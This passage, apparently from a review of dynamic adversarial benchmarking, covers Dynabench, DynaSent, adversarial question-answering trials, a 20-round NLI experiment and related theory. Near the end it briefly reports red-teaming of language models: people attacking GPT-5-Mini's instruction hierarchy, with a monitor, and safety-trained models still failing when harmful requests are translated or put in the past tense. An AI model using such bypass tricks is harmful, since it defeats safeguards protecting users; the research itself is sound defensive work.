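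After one round of retraining, the model caught 91% of the hateful entries but cleared only 67% of the harmless ones, a smaller share than before retraining. It may have started flagging too many entries because 65% of those in Round 1 were hateful. Later rounds were split evenly between hateful and harmless entries.

The 94% score on HateCheck is not fully independent of the training data, because the list of weaknesses that annotators received in round 2 came from much the same literature as HateCheck. After removing capitals and punctuation, Vidgen and colleagues found 21 entries that matched HateCheck. That is far too few to produce the gain directly, but the annotators were still practising on weaknesses similar to those HateCheck tests. HateCheck can also only show that a model lacks certain weaknesses. It does not measure accuracy on ordinary social media posts, where hate is much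 rarer than the 54% in this dataset.

### Sentiment: editing a sentence or starting from nothing

The task in DynaSent is to judge whether a sentence is positive, negative or neutral. Potts and colleagues worried that people who write many sentences fall into habits, so they took the first round's sentences from existing Yelp reviews. They used a model to find sentences it was likely to misjudge, such as those it called positive in a one-star review. Five crowd workers labelled each sentence, and the model was wrong on 47% of the sentences.

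A new model trained on this data then went onto Dynabench for the second round, where the team tried two ways of writing. Some workers started with an empty box, while others received a real sentence from a review and could edit it freely. Most changed it, and the results were longer and used a larger vocabulary, closer in both respects to the naturally occurring sentences of round 1. Workers with an empty box kept reusing the same tricks. Dozens of their examples attribute an opinion to someone else and then deny it, as in "They said it would be great, but they were wrong".

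After these small pilots, Potts and colleagues stopped having workers write sentences in an empty box and kept the examples written that way out of the test set. The pilots compared the language of the examples and did not test whether a model learns more from edited sentences, though annotation artifacts arise when workers repeat the same tricks.

Retraining after the first round greatly raised macro-F1 on the new test but lowered it on two of three older ones.

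| Test | Before | After round 1 data |
|---|---|---|
| DynaSent round 1 | 33.3 | 81.4 |
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank | 72.2 | 72.7 |
| Yelp reviews | 79.7 | 73.1 |
| Amazon reviews | 76.6 | 72.5 |

The 33.3 is at chance level because the team chose test sentences to produce that score. Potts and colleagues attribute the losses mainly to the neutral label. Older datasets label three-star reviews as neutral, although these usually mix praise and complaint. DynaSent uses the label only for sentences with no sentiment. The team also cut the Amazon training data from 3 million reviews to 400,000 and the Yelp data from 650,000 to 90,000, which alone could have hurt performance on reviews from those sites. They planned a second version of DynaSent for when models had solved the first two rounds.

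### Objections from the founders and others

Kiela and colleagues published objections to their own platform along with replies, and in several replies they concede the point. They accept that adversarial writing could produce unnatural data, and recommend mixing adversarial data with ordinary data and giving writers real sentences to start from, as DynaSent did. They add that all crowdsourced text is somewhat artificial, because the people writing it aren't trying to communicate anything.

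Another worry is the cyclical "progress" that results when writers fixate on one model's weaknesses. Besides keeping the earlier tests, Kiela and colleagues suggest putting several different models in the loop. They argue that writers will find and remove any remaining bias "in the limit", meaning over a very large number of rounds. They admit that no one can include models that do not exist yet, and assume that a varied group of good current models is close enough.

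Sam Bowman of New York University rejected that assumption for tests, though not for training data. In a keynote summarized in *The First Workshop on Dynamic Adversarial Data Collection (DADC)* (2022), he argued that fixed test sets collected this way cannot fairly compare future models. Writers look for sentences that are hard for the current model, so the mix of sentences drifts away from the task. The test also disadvantages models that resemble the one in the loop, because they tend to make the same mistakes. RoBERTa's low starting scores on the later Adversarial NLI tests are an example. Bowman still considered the live error rate a reasonable way to compare models side by side.

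Kiela and colleagues answer the complaint that results can't be compared if the test keeps changing by noting that machine translation researchers already live with this. Their main competition issues new texts each year, and nobody compares a score from 2014 with one from 2016. This is a fair answer for a competition, but measuring whether models improve from round to round requires running the old models on the new tests.

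Tasks in which the model writes freely are harder to fit into the loop, because there is no single correct answer to compare with. Kiela and colleagues suggest turning such tasks into multiple choice or asking the writer whether the answer is good enough, and concede that they need more research. (Chatbot Arena later avoided the problem by having people choose between two models' answers.)

The founders had only bet that hard examples would be worth their higher cost. A year later, Kiela (2022), in *Rethinking Benchmarking in AI*, presented a more practical approach. In experiments by Max Bartolo and others, a second model suggested questions and answers for the writer to use or change. The share of examples that fooled the question-answering model was 6.08%, compared with 0.63% for ordinary, non-adversarial collection, and the median time per example was 43.8 seconds instead of 56.3. If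 these results hold elsewhere, this method would remove much of the extra cost, though some of the text would then come from a model with its own patterns of writing.

The founders were least certain whether adversarial data is generally better for training. They called a model in the loop "obviously useful for evaluation" but said its value for training was less clear, and they expected that value to vary by task.

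### Dynaboard: running old models on new tests

In May 2021, Facebook added a service that partly solves the problem of changing tests. *Dynaboard* (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) describes how researchers upload a whole model to the service instead of a list of its answers. When a task gains a new test, the service can run every stored model on it, so a model from round 1 gets a score on round 4 without help from its creators. Anyone can also interact with the uploaded models, and task owners can use the best ones in the loop for the next round.

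Dynaboard measures speed, memory use, robustness to typing errors and paraphrases, and fairness, as well as accuracy or F1. The fairness test swaps names and gendered words and checks whether the prediction changes. A single number, the Dynascore, combines all of these:

Dynascore = sum over all measures of [ weight × value ÷ exchange rate ]

The exchange rate is the amount of a measure that is worth one point of performance, estimated from the trade-offs among models already on the leaderboard. If half a gigabyte of memory is worth one point, a model that uses one gigabyte less gets credit for two points. Performance has half the total weight by default, but users can change this. When Ma and colleagues moved much of the weight in the sentiment task to speed and memory, FastText, a small and much less accurate model, rose from last place to third.

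The leaderboard still ranked models on stored test sets. It did not yet use the validated model error rate, which Meta AI had called the real measure at the launch and which Ma and colleagues hoped to add later. Its NLI ranking also included no rounds after the original three of Adversarial NLI.

### Dynatask, and how many tasks ran many rounds

Adding a task to Dynabench originally took months of programming. On the platform's first anniversary, Facebook AI (2021) announced Dynatask, which builds the web pages for a task from a short settings file. The file lists what people type, what the model returns and how to score it. By then, the platform had collected 400,000 raw examples and led to eight papers.

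Thrush, Tirumala and colleagues (2022), in *Dynatask*, give the fullest count of its activity.

| Dynabench in April 2022 | |
|---|---|
| Tasks, including private ones | 24 |
| Rounds of data collection | 38 |
| Examples collected | 559,229 |
| Checks of examples by other people | 436,922 |
| Crowd workers | 5,595 |
| Uploaded models | 589 |

That is an average of 1.6 rounds per task, but the rounds were very unevenly spread. The first four tasks had 13, by Kiela and colleagues' count. In a single project, *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues ran 20 rounds on ten short passages. If the total of 38 includes all of these, the remaining 19 tasks had five rounds between them.

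Two of the original tasks, NLI and hate speech, reached at least four rounds. Three of the NLI rounds predate the platform, and the fourth was tiny when Kiela and colleagues reported on it. Only the 20-round experiment ran long enough to provide much evidence about "indefinite" improvement, and its creators designed it for that purpose.

Money is a likely reason, because Facebook had paid the writers for the first four tasks, while task owners under Dynatask had to find and pay their own writers. Each round also requires people to check the data and retrain the model, and a new dataset can be published after one or two rounds.

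Many later tasks did not need repeated rounds or did not collect examples at all. Researchers used the platform to gather hard questions about images, quiz questions and hateful messages containing emoji. The organizers of a translation competition covering more than 10,000 language pairs used only its leaderboard and model testing. DADC Workshop's *The DADC Shared Task* (2022) asked each team for 100 questions that would fool a question-answering model, which stayed the same throughout. In a second contest, each team submitted 10,000 training examples, and the organizers used the questions from the first contest to test models trained on those examples. Together, the two contests covered most of the steps in a round, but no one then tried to fool the new models.

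### The move to MLCommons

By the summer of 2022, Dynabench was moving to MLCommons, an industry consortium known for its MLPerf tests of computer hardware. The platform had more than 1,800 registered users, by MLCommons's count, when the consortium set up a working group for it. MLCommons's plans for the platform centred on DataPerf, a series of contests in which teams try to produce the best training data for a fixed model. Sometime after the first DataPerf results came out in late 2023, MLCommons merged the two projects into one group for research on data.

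MLCommons' *Data-centric ML* page lists that group's goals, including three new Dynabench tasks a year (with safety as a major one), features for experiments on large language models, and "a sustainable funding model". Neither this page nor the merger announcement mentions a further round for any of the four original tasks.

Researchers continued to use the platform as a leaderboard. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports that a contest for language models trained on very little text took all its entries through Dynabench. The organizers wanted a leaderboard that would accept new models after the contest ended, and they collected no data from people trying to fool the models. In July 2025, MLCommons still listed the Dynabench code among its public projects.

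Adversarial NLI and DynaSent recruited their workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Amazon announced that it would permanently close the service on September 30, 2026, so anyone who wants to run another round now needs a different source of writers.

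## A randomized trial of adversarial questions

Researchers in question answering ran an experiment with a control group of people who wrote ordinary examples for the same pay, and the results were mostly unfavourable to adversarial data. Neither Adversarial NLI nor the hate speech project had such a control group.

In this task, a model reads a passage and a question and selects the words in the passage that answer it. The standard dataset is SQuAD, for which crowd workers wrote questions about Wikipedia passages. There are two usual scores. Exact match is the percentage of answers identical to the reference answer, while F1 gives partial credit for shared words:

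F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of words in the model's answer that appear in the reference answer, and recall is the share of words in the reference answer that appear in the model's. If the reference is "New York" and the model selects "New York City", exact match is 0, precision is 2/3, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.8, usually written as 80.

### Questions written against three models

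In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) had crowd workers write questions that BiDAF, BERT or RoBERTa would answer incorrectly. BiDAF is the oldest and weakest of the three models, and RoBERTa is the strongest. Each worker typed a question, highlighted the right answer and then saw the model's answer. If the two answers had an F1 overlap above 40, the attempt failed and the worker tried again. Workers succeeded in 59.4% of attempts against BiDAF, 47.1% against BERT and 44.0% against RoBERTa. The team kept only the successful questions, 12,000 per model, and spent about $27,000 in total.

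All the models in the loop had been trained only on SQuAD, so these were three parallel experiments, not three rounds. The team then fine-tuned fresh copies of RoBERTa on 10,000 questions of each kind, and on 10,000 SQuAD questions about the same passages. The table gives F1 scores.

| Training questions | SQuAD | Beat BiDAF | Beat BERT | Beat RoBERTa | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
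| SQuAD | 82.8 | 53.8 | 34.0 | 22.1 | 62.8 |
| Beat BiDAF | 80.0 | 64.3 | 51.5 | 39.9 | 66.9 |
| Beat BERT | 75.1 | 60.7 | 49.8 | 38.8 | 63.6 |
| Beat RoBERTa | 72.1 | 57.1 | 49.5 | 41.0 | 61.6 |

Questions written against a weak model still helped a strong one. On questions that had beaten RoBERTa, RoBERTa scored 39.9 after training on those that had beaten BiDAF, almost as high as after training on its own failures (41.0). This is encouraging for training in repeated rounds, because data from early rounds can stay useful after the model improves. BiDAF gained nothing from the questions that had beaten it. It scored 11.6 on further questions of the same kind after training on them, compared with 15.7 after training on SQuAD.

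The first column shows that the stronger the model in the loop, the worse RoBERTa scored on ordinary questions after training on the resulting data. Training on questions it had itself got wrong lowered its score by more than ten points. The questions had become less typical. In samples of 100, the passage stated the answer almost word for word for 57% of SQuAD questions but only 8% of those that BiDAF got wrong.

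Mixing the two kinds of data removed this loss. RoBERTa scored 86.3 on SQuAD after training on the full SQuAD training set, and between 86.5 and 86.7 when Bartolo and colleagues added any one of the adversarial sets. Adding the questions that RoBERTa had answered wrongly raised its score on the test made of such questions from 26.7 to 45.9. With all three sets added, it scored 86.9 on SQuAD and 52.7 on the hardest test.

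The comparison matched the passages and the number of questions but not the writers. SQuAD's workers had written their questions years earlier under different conditions, so some of the differences could have come from the writers rather than the model in the loop.

### Assigning the writers at random

In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned Mechanical Turk workers to three groups. One group tried to fool BERT, another tried to fool ELECTRA, a model of a similar type, and the third wrote questions without seeing any model. Of the 984 workers who took part, 741 wrote questions.

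All three groups worked from the same 10,000 passages, each the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article. Workers wrote five questions per passage for a base payment of $0.75. Those in the adversarial groups received another $0.15 for each question that fooled the model, so they could double their pay. The study produced more than 150,000 questions, took seven months and cost about $50,000, including pilots.

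The team then built three training sets of equal size for each model in the loop. If two of a passage's five adversarial questions had fooled BERT, for example, the "fooled" set received those two, the "random" set received any two of the five, and the standard set received two questions about the same passage from the group that saw no model. Each of the three sets for BERT had 11,330 questions. The team fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA on every set, repeating each run ten times.

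On the adversarial tests from *Beat the AI*, RoBERTa did clearly better after training on questions that had fooled BERT than after standard training. Kaushik and colleagues report gains in exact match of 9.1, 9.3 and 6.2 points on the tests built against RoBERTa, BERT and BiDAF. (Calculated from the scores in their table, the second gain is 10.2.) The other models benefited less. BERT gained 1.9 and 0.6 points on the first two tests and lost 5 on the third.

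The more important test used 12 outside datasets known as MRQA, which include questions about news, biomedical research, school exams and trivia. BERT did significantly better on 9 of the 12 when trained on standard data than when trained on the adversarial data collected against it, and the gap was more than 10 points of exact match on 6 of them. On BioASQ, the biomedical dataset, BERT scored 35.1 after standard training and 23.5 after training on the questions that had fooled it.

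The clearest exception was DROP, where RoBERTa scored 34.1 when trained on the fooled set and 24.4 when trained on the standard one. DROP was itself collected adversarially, with BiDAF in the loop, so this result fits the general pattern that adversarial data helped on adversarial tests and usually hurt elsewhere.

### Successful attacks compared with all attempts

Most adversarial projects ask people to fool a model and then keep only the questions that do. The random set separates these two steps. The scores below are exact-match scores averaged over the 12 outside datasets. "Original" refers to the 23,100 questions on which the models in the loop had trained, taken from Natural Questions, a dataset of real search queries.

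| Training data | BERT | BERT, with original added | RoBERTa | RoBERTa, with original added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fooled BERT | 23.4 | 29.3 | 38.0 | 42.2 |
| Random attempts to fool BERT | 30.2 | 33.6 | 42.6 | 47.0 |
| Standard | 33.2 | 35.4 | 43.9 | 47.7 |
| Original only | 20.2 | | 46.6 | |

Most of the drop in performance came from training only on the questions that fooled the model. RoBERTa scored only 1.3 points lower when trained on a random sample of attempts than when trained on standard questions, but almost 6 points lower when trained on the questions that fooled the model. The random sample also kept nearly all of the benefit on the adversarial tests. On the test built against RoBERTa, training on the random sample gave an exact-match score of 21.3, compared with 21.9 for the questions that fooled the model and 12.8 for standard questions. Kaushik and colleagues concluded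 that trying to fool a model may matter more than succeeding.

Adversarial NLI found that confirmed errors were much more useful than failed attempts, which seems to contradict this result. But Nie and colleagues tested only on confirmed errors, and such tests favour training data of the same kind.

Wrongly highlighted answers may also have weakened the fooled set. Other workers checked only about 20% of the questions, and the team discarded all the work of anyone who got 20% or more of the checked questions wrong. The mistakes that remained would tend to end up in the fooled set, because a question with a wrongly highlighted answer will usually count as fooling the model.

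The table also shows a limit to the advice to mix adversarial and ordinary data. On held-out questions from the original dataset, mixing worked as it had in *Beat the AI*. RoBERTa scored 41.4 on exact match when trained on the fooled set alone, 72.6 with the mixture and 73.5 with the original data alone. On the outside datasets, however, adding the fooled set to the original data lowered RoBERTa's average from 46.6 to 42.2, while adding random attempts or standard questions raised it slightly. Mixing protects performance on the kind of ordinary question in the mixture, but a test from the same source will not reveal a loss elsewhere.

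### How the questions changed

The groups differed only in their instructions, pay and access to a model, so the differences between their questions show how the adversarial task affects what people write. The table shows counts of opening words in validation sets of 1,130 questions each.

| First word | Fooled BERT | Random attempts to fool BERT | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| What | 587 | 492 | 416 |
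| Who | 159 | 182 | 220 |
| When | 50 | 103 | 148 |

BERT was probably good at finding names and dates, and workers who noticed this stopped asking about them. Keeping only the successful questions then removed half of the remaining "when" questions. The same thing happened with ELECTRA. Out of 1,456 questions, the number about dates fell from 223 in the standard set to 157 among random attempts and 86 among successful ones.

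Questions requiring numerical reasoning were more common against BERT (18 in a sample of 100 random attempts) than in the standard sample (7), but there was no such increase against ELECTRA. A training set collected this way therefore reflects the weaknesses of one model and under-represents easy questions that still appear in other tests.

Kaushik and colleagues suggest giving workers an existing question to edit, as Potts and colleagues did with review sentences in DynaSent, but did not test whether this improves the trained model.

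### A second trial with the opposite result

In *Models in the Loop* (2021), Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues also assigned workers at random to write adversarial or ordinary questions about passages from a common pool. They collected 2,000 validated training questions per group and fine-tuned ELECTRA on each set. This time, the model trained on adversarial questions did better on all 12 outside datasets, with an average F1 of 58.8 against 52.0. It did slightly worse on SQuAD, at 85.0 against 85.7. When the team added 2,000 SQuAD questions to each set, the adversarial set still gave better results on the outside datasets, at 60.1 against 56.1.

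How the team selected questions may explain part of the disagreement. The model in the loop was so strong that only 1.86% of the adversarial questions fooled it, and the team kept the others too. The training set therefore consisted almost entirely of questions that hadn't fooled the model, and three people had checked each question. That makes it much closer to the random set in the earlier trial than to the fooled set.

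It can't be the whole explanation, since random attempts did slightly worse than standard questions in that trial. The sets here were less than a fifth as large, and the team notes that adversarial data tends to have a larger advantage when data is scarce, probably because the questions are more varied. The paper also doesn't report how much these scores vary across repeated training runs. The two trials are good evidence against training only on successful attacks, but they don't show whether a full set of adversarial attempts is better than ordinary data.

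Both trials covered a single round with small models. Nobody retrained the model in the loop and sent it back to the writers, so they had no reason to move on from its initial weaknesses. Wallace and colleagues did retrain the model between rounds in their 20-round experiment, and their results were more favourable to adversarial data.

### Synthetic questions and writing assistants

A model can learn to imitate human adversarial questions, which may be expensive to collect. *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* (2021) describes a system that picks likely answers from a passage and generates a question for each. The question generator was trained on the *Beat the AI* questions and 10,000 SQuAD questions.

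Six question-answering models then check each question. If at least five give the intended answer, the system keeps the question. If fewer than five do, but at least two agree on another answer, that answer replaces the intended one. The system discards the rest. This produced 314,811 questions, and RoBERTa trained on them before training on the human-written data.

F1 on the test built against RoBERTa rose from 53.1 to 58.0, and scores improved on 9 of the 12 outside datasets. The researchers also ran a randomized trial in which workers tried to fool one of four versions of RoBERTa without knowing which.

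| Training data | Validated error rate, averaged over workers |
|---|---|
| SQuAD | 20.7% |
| + *Beat the AI* questions | 17.6% |
| + 314,811 synthetic questions | 8.8% |
| + a further 1.5 million synthetic questions | 12.3% |

The synthetic questions halved the error rate without requiring people to write any more questions, a much larger improvement than the human adversarial questions made alone. Adding five times as many synthetic questions, on passages from outside SQuAD, made the model easier to fool again. None of the four versions trained on a similar number of synthetic questions in the ordinary SQuAD style, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from imitating adversarial writers and how much from having more data.

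Writing assistants are models that suggest questions but keep a person involved. Kiela described them in 2022, and *Models in the Loop* tested them in 18 of its 20 settings. In the most efficient setting, the assistant was trained on adversarial questions, suggested an answer with each question, and started with suggestions that the question-answering model got wrong. Workers in this setting fooled the question-answering model with 9.46% of their questions, compared with 1.86% without an assistant. The median time per confirmed fooling question was 668 seconds, compared with 4,863 without an assistant.

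But that setting scored 55.2 on the outside datasets, below the 58.8 for adversarial writing without help, and no other assisted setting beat 58.8 either. Some assisted settings did better on the hardest adversarial tests, by up to 6.1 points, and a few did slightly better on the outside datasets once the team added SQuAD questions. As in the first trial, a higher fooling rate did not reliably mean that the data would work better elsewhere.

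### Evidence from larger models

Much larger models still do worse on adversarial questions than on ordinary ones. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters scored substantially lower on adversarial question answering, including Dynabench's, than on SQuAD.

Some adversarial tests, however, are no longer hard for models. Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, compared skilled people with skilled models on four sets of questions and penalized ambiguous questions. Models have had the advantage since 2022 on FM2, a set of claims that players of a fact-checking game wrote to mislead others. The researchers' own set remained the most adversarial. Trivia experts wrote it in 2023 with small models such as DistilBERT and T5 in the loop, yet in 2024 skilled people still found it easier than models including GPT-4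 did. *Beat the AI* also found that questions aimed at a weak model can remain useful for a stronger one.

More recent training experiments use larger models and concern harmful requests, often written by another model. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes fine-tuning Llama 2-chat 7B on machine-written attacks alone. The model became much more resistant to held-out attacks from the same generator, but its helpfulness dropped by 0.5%. Adding ordinary data would probably have prevented the drop, though the thesis did not test this. Resistance to unfamiliar attacks is harder to achieve. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) reports that models trained with current adversarial methods can still fail when someone translates a harmful request or puts it in the past tense.

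## Twenty rounds of collection compared with ordinary data

Wallace and colleagues thought earlier experiments had stopped too soon. In one to three rounds, people find some of a model's weaknesses and retraining fixes them, but the model doesn't necessarily get better at anything except adversarial tests. Over many rounds, they argued, writers would move on to new weaknesses as the model changed, until the data covered most of what the task requires. To test this, they ran NLI collection for 20 rounds, with two comparison groups. They released the results in October 2021 and published them in May 2022.

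### Three groups of writers and ten passages

The experiment had three parallel arms. In the ordinary arm, crowd workers wrote hypotheses without seeing a model. In the fixed-model arm, workers tried to fool a model that stayed the same for all 20 rounds. In the retrained-model arm, workers tried to fool a model that the team retrained after every round. Each arm had its own workers, so nobody could carry tricks from one arm to another.

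The starting model was RoBERTa, fine-tuned on SNLI, MultiNLI and FEVER. Each arm collected 550 hypotheses a round, or 11,000 over twenty rounds, and other people checked the labels.

Earlier studies lacked a fixed-model arm. Comparing this arm with the ordinary arm shows the effect of having people try to fool a model, and comparing it with the retrained-model arm shows the added effect of retraining.

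All three arms used the same ten passages, so each arm collected about 1,100 hypotheses per passage, whereas SNLI's workers had written three per sentence. Kiela, one of the researchers, later explained that using so few passages let the team run many rounds and gave it some hope of reaching the point where new data stops helping. Kiela added that ten passages could still include a broad range of language, and that experts could write a thorough test for so few.

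That test had about 1,000 items. The experts wrote them without a model in the loop, so RoBERTa did not start at the disadvantage it had on the later Adversarial NLI tests. But the test covers the same ten passages as the training data, so it measures how well a model handles new sentences about passages it was trained on.

### Ordinary data led for four rounds

For the first four rounds, the model trained on ordinary data scored highest. Nearly every earlier project had stopped by this point, and anyone who stopped here would have concluded that adversarial collection was a waste of money. The ordinary arm then leveled off, while the retrained-model arm kept improving and was ahead of both others after 20 rounds.

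The retrained model's final accuracy was 84.4%, with 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary data, which implies about 79% accuracy for the latter. People scored 93.2% on the same test, so the retrained model closed a little over a third of the gap between the ordinary-data model and people. With 1,000 test items, a lead of five or six points is too large to attribute to chance in the choice of items.

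The early lead of ordinary data is consistent with the one-round trial in question answering, where models trained on ordinary questions usually did better on outside tests. A few hundred attacks on a single model are a lopsided sample of the task, and it probably takes attacks on several retrained models to make the combined sample balanced. The number of examples can't be the whole explanation, because each training set in that trial was about as large as the full set of data for one arm here.

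The team stopped after round 20 because the gains were levelling off, even in the best arm, which was still almost nine points below human accuracy. It is unclear whether the limit came from RoBERTa, the writers' imagination or the ten passages.

### The same comparison at equal cost

The 26% figure comes from comparing equal numbers of examples. But an adversarial example cost about twice as much as an ordinary one, roughly the same ratio as between the reported prices for Adversarial NLI and SNLI. A team with a fixed budget can therefore buy either one round of adversarial collection or two rounds of ordinary collection. The table shows how far each arm would have progressed for the same money, with the price of one ordinary hypothesis set to 1.

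| Total spent | Ordinary arm | Retrained-model arm |
|---|---|---|
| 2,200 | Round 4 | Round 2 |
| 4,400 | Round 8 | Round 4 |
| 11,000 | Round 20 | Round 10 |
| 22,000 | Round 40 (never run) | Round 20 |

On a small budget, ordinary data is clearly the better choice. After four rounds, it gave better results than adversarial data even with the same number of examples, and four adversarial rounds cost as much as eight ordinary ones.

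The 11,000 row compares all 20 rounds of ordinary data with the first ten rounds of the retrained-model arm. The ordinary arm had levelled off long before round 20, so its last ten rounds added little. The retrained-model arm was probably ahead at this point too, though by less than at the end. The last row is a guess, because nobody collected 40 rounds of ordinary data. If the ordinary arm had stayed flat, it would not have caught up however much more was spent on it.

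At equal cost, the case for the loop therefore depends more on the flattening of gains from ordinary data than on the 26%. Adversarial collection is worth its price once ordinary examples have stopped helping, which happens quickly with ten passages. A project with fresh passages for every writer might not reach that point for a long time, and until then it could keep buying the cheaper ordinary examples. The price per example also leaves out the work of retraining and redeploying a model after each round.

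### More varied sentences and fewer artifacts

Wallace and colleagues then compared the hypotheses themselves. Those from dynamic adversarial collection used more varied words and sentence structures than the ordinary ones. They were also more complex and harder for models, and they contained fewer annotation artifacts.

This may explain why the ordinary arm flattened. Workers who write without a model have no reason to avoid obvious sentences about a passage, and after several hundred hypotheses most of those have already been written. When workers face a retrained model, the obvious sentences no longer earn anything. In his talk, Kiela presented diversity as the key to the result. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't prove it, since no arm made ordinary data more diverse by other means, such as banning repeated phrases. Adversarial data can also still contain artifacts, though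 fewer, as the hypothesis-only check on Adversarial NLI showed.

The rate at which writers fooled the model fell over time only in the retrained-model arm. This is more informative than the error rates from earlier projects, which could not separate changes in the model from changes in the writers. Writers in the fixed-model arm did not become steadily worse at fooling the model, so the fall in the other arm is good evidence that the retrained model was getting harder to fool, at least on these ten passages.

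*IH-Challenge* (2026) found a similar fall after retraining a much larger model once. In its experiment, 127 people across the United States tried to make OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini violate the order of priority among its instructions, refining their attacks as they went. The table compares the original model with a version retrained to resist such attacks.

| | Original | Retrained | Retrained, with a monitor |
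|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that succeeded | 1.5% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Tasks on which an attack succeeded | 36.2% | 11.7% | 7.1% |
| Average attempts per task | 33 | 52 | 43 |

The monitor was the retrained model, run a second time to check its answers for violations. Attackers had to persist longer against the retrained model, but they still beat it on more than one task in nine. The error rate per attempt can look close to zero even when a persistent person has a fair chance of success. The same would apply to a falling error rate in an NLI loop, where writers may make several attempts on the same passage.

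### A different model and different texts

The team used RoBERTa both as the model in the loop and as the model they trained on the results, so the data might suit RoBERTa in particular. To check, they trained ALBERT, a Google model related to BERT, on each of the three datasets. It scored 83.1% with the ordinary data, 84.6% with the fixed-model data and 85.8% with the retrained-model data.

The datasets rank in the order that the argument for the loop predicts, and the data from attacks on RoBERTa did not harm a different model. But the first and last figures differ by 2.7 points, or 16% fewer errors, which is about half the gap for RoBERTa. On a test of this size, chance could account for much of that difference, and the 1.5- and 1.2-point steps between neighbouring datasets are too small to interpret.

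Switching from RoBERTa to ALBERT while keeping the cheaper ordinary data raised accuracy from about 79% to 83.1%. Keeping RoBERTa and paying twice as much for 20 rounds of adversarial data raised it to 84.4%. Using a better model therefore gave most of the benefit of the adversarial data, much as it later did on the Adversarial NLI tests.

The results were less encouraging on other texts, where the more diverse, more complex data with fewer artifacts gave no advantage. The team tested the models on MultiNLI and on HANS, which checks whether a model relies on shared words. A typical HANS item pairs "The lawyer was thanked by the judge" with "The lawyer thanked the judge", which uses nearly the same words but doesn't follow. The three arms did about equally well on both tests.

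The training data partly explains this. The starting model had already trained on MultiNLI's training set, so it had little left to gain there, and the 11,000 new examples were few compared with the data it had already seen. The HANS result is harder to explain, because HANS tests for the kind of shortcut that a writer trying to fool the model should discover and a retrained model should unlearn. Perhaps the writers never concentrated on that shortcut, or the models learned the ten passages very well and little about the language in general.

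Adversarial data did no harm on these tests, but it often did in the one-round question-answering trial. *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (2022), which proves that such rounds can stall, cites both experiments as evidence that adversarial collection does not necessarily improve performance or robustness. That is fair for HANS and MultiNLI, but it leaves out the 26% on the expert test.

Kiela left open how unnatural adversarial examples are and how much that matters. The expert test can't settle this, because experts trying to cover a range of linguistic phenomena don't write like ordinary users either. Repeating the experiment with several hundred passages, and testing on passages that no writer had seen, would be more informative than running another 20 rounds on the same ten.

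### Other long experiments with people

Nobody appears to have published such a repetition, or any later experiment in which people attacked a retrained model for as many as 20 rounds. The evidence for long adversarial loops therefore still comes from one experiment, with models from 2019. Madaan and colleagues observed that researchers now rarely use NLI, the task in that experiment, to evaluate large language models.

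The experiments closest in length used cooperative people. Kojima, Suhr and Artzi (2021), in *Continual Learning for Grounded Instruction Generation by Observing Human Following Behavior*, trained a model to write instructions in a game where two players collect cards. A paid worker followed each instruction, and the model learned from the worker's movements and answers to two yes-or-no questions. Suhr and Artzi (2022), in *Continual Learning for Instruction Following from Realtime Feedback*, reversed the roles, so people gave an agent instructions and pressed buttons to approve or disapprove as it moved. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Continually Improving Extractive QA via Human Feedback*, had workers ask questions they didn't know the answer to and mark each reply as correct, partially correct or wrong.

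| | Rounds | What improved | First model | Last model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kojima and colleagues | 14 | Instructions that led workers to the right cards | 44.7% | 79.3% |
| Suhr and Artzi | 11 | Instructions that the agent carried out correctly | 66.7% | 82.1% |
| Gao and colleagues | 9 | F1 on a test of workers' own questions | 39 | 67 |

These gains were large and fairly cheap. The 14 rounds cost $2,895 and the 11 rounds cost $15,944, while the nine rounds of question answering needed only about 1,800 interactions. But the models started from little data (at most 512 examples in most of the question-answering experiments), so they had more room to improve than RoBERTa did after training on hundreds of thousands of NLI examples.

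People also get better at working with a model, which can look like improvement in the model itself. To measure this, the researchers in both card-game experiments brought back the first model at the end and randomly assigned it to some games without telling the workers. Kojima and colleagues found no effect, with the first model at 44.8% in the first round and 45.1% in the last. In the other experiment, the first model rose from 66.7% to 70.4% without retraining, and Suhr and Artzi attribute roughly 20% of the total improvement to the users. Researchers could run the same check in an adversarial loop with only a few hundred extra interactions.

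Progress was uneven. The instruction-following agent began to plateau after the sixth round, possibly because its model was too limited. In the 14-round experiment, the completion rate for three-card instructions rose from 1.6% to 32.9%, slowly at first and faster from around round eight. *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (2024) reports six rounds with live users, in which the best system stopped improving in rounds 4 and 5 and then improved again. Two rounds without improvement are therefore a poor reason to stop, although Wallace and colleagues had many more rounds to judge from.

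Long loops can also have side effects that the main score doesn't measure. The model that wrote card-game instructions used shorter sentences and fewer different words over the rounds. Among 100 faulty instructions, the number that left out necessary details rose from 8 in the first round to 26 in the last, although faulty instructions became much rarer overall. Kojima and colleagues suspect that the model was reinforcing its own word choices, because it had written a growing share of the sentences it was trained on. The adversarial NLI loop had the opposite tendency, because people wrote every sentence and had a reason to vary them.

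Some loops run for more than 20 rounds, but a program generates the attacks instead of people. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) describes adversarial training that adds 200 attacks per round and mixes them with ordinary examples. The largest models, with 12 billion parameters, trained for five rounds and the smallest for 60, or 250 with the simplest attack, so that each size used a similar amount of computing. Successful attacks became harder to find as training went on, so the researchers made the attack program stronger from round to round. With human writers, the equivalent would be to pay for more attempts or hire more skilled people.

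## Why gains can stop after three rounds: a mathematical account

Gains levelled off in the 20-round experiment, but the results did not show why. Kiela and colleagues had hoped that collecting a model's errors and training on them would create a "virtuous cycle". Ali Shirali, Rediet Abebe and Moritz Hardt analysed this process mathematically in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*. They proved that three rounds can greatly reduce the error, but that further rounds, however many, may not bring it close to zero, even if people find every mistake the model makes.

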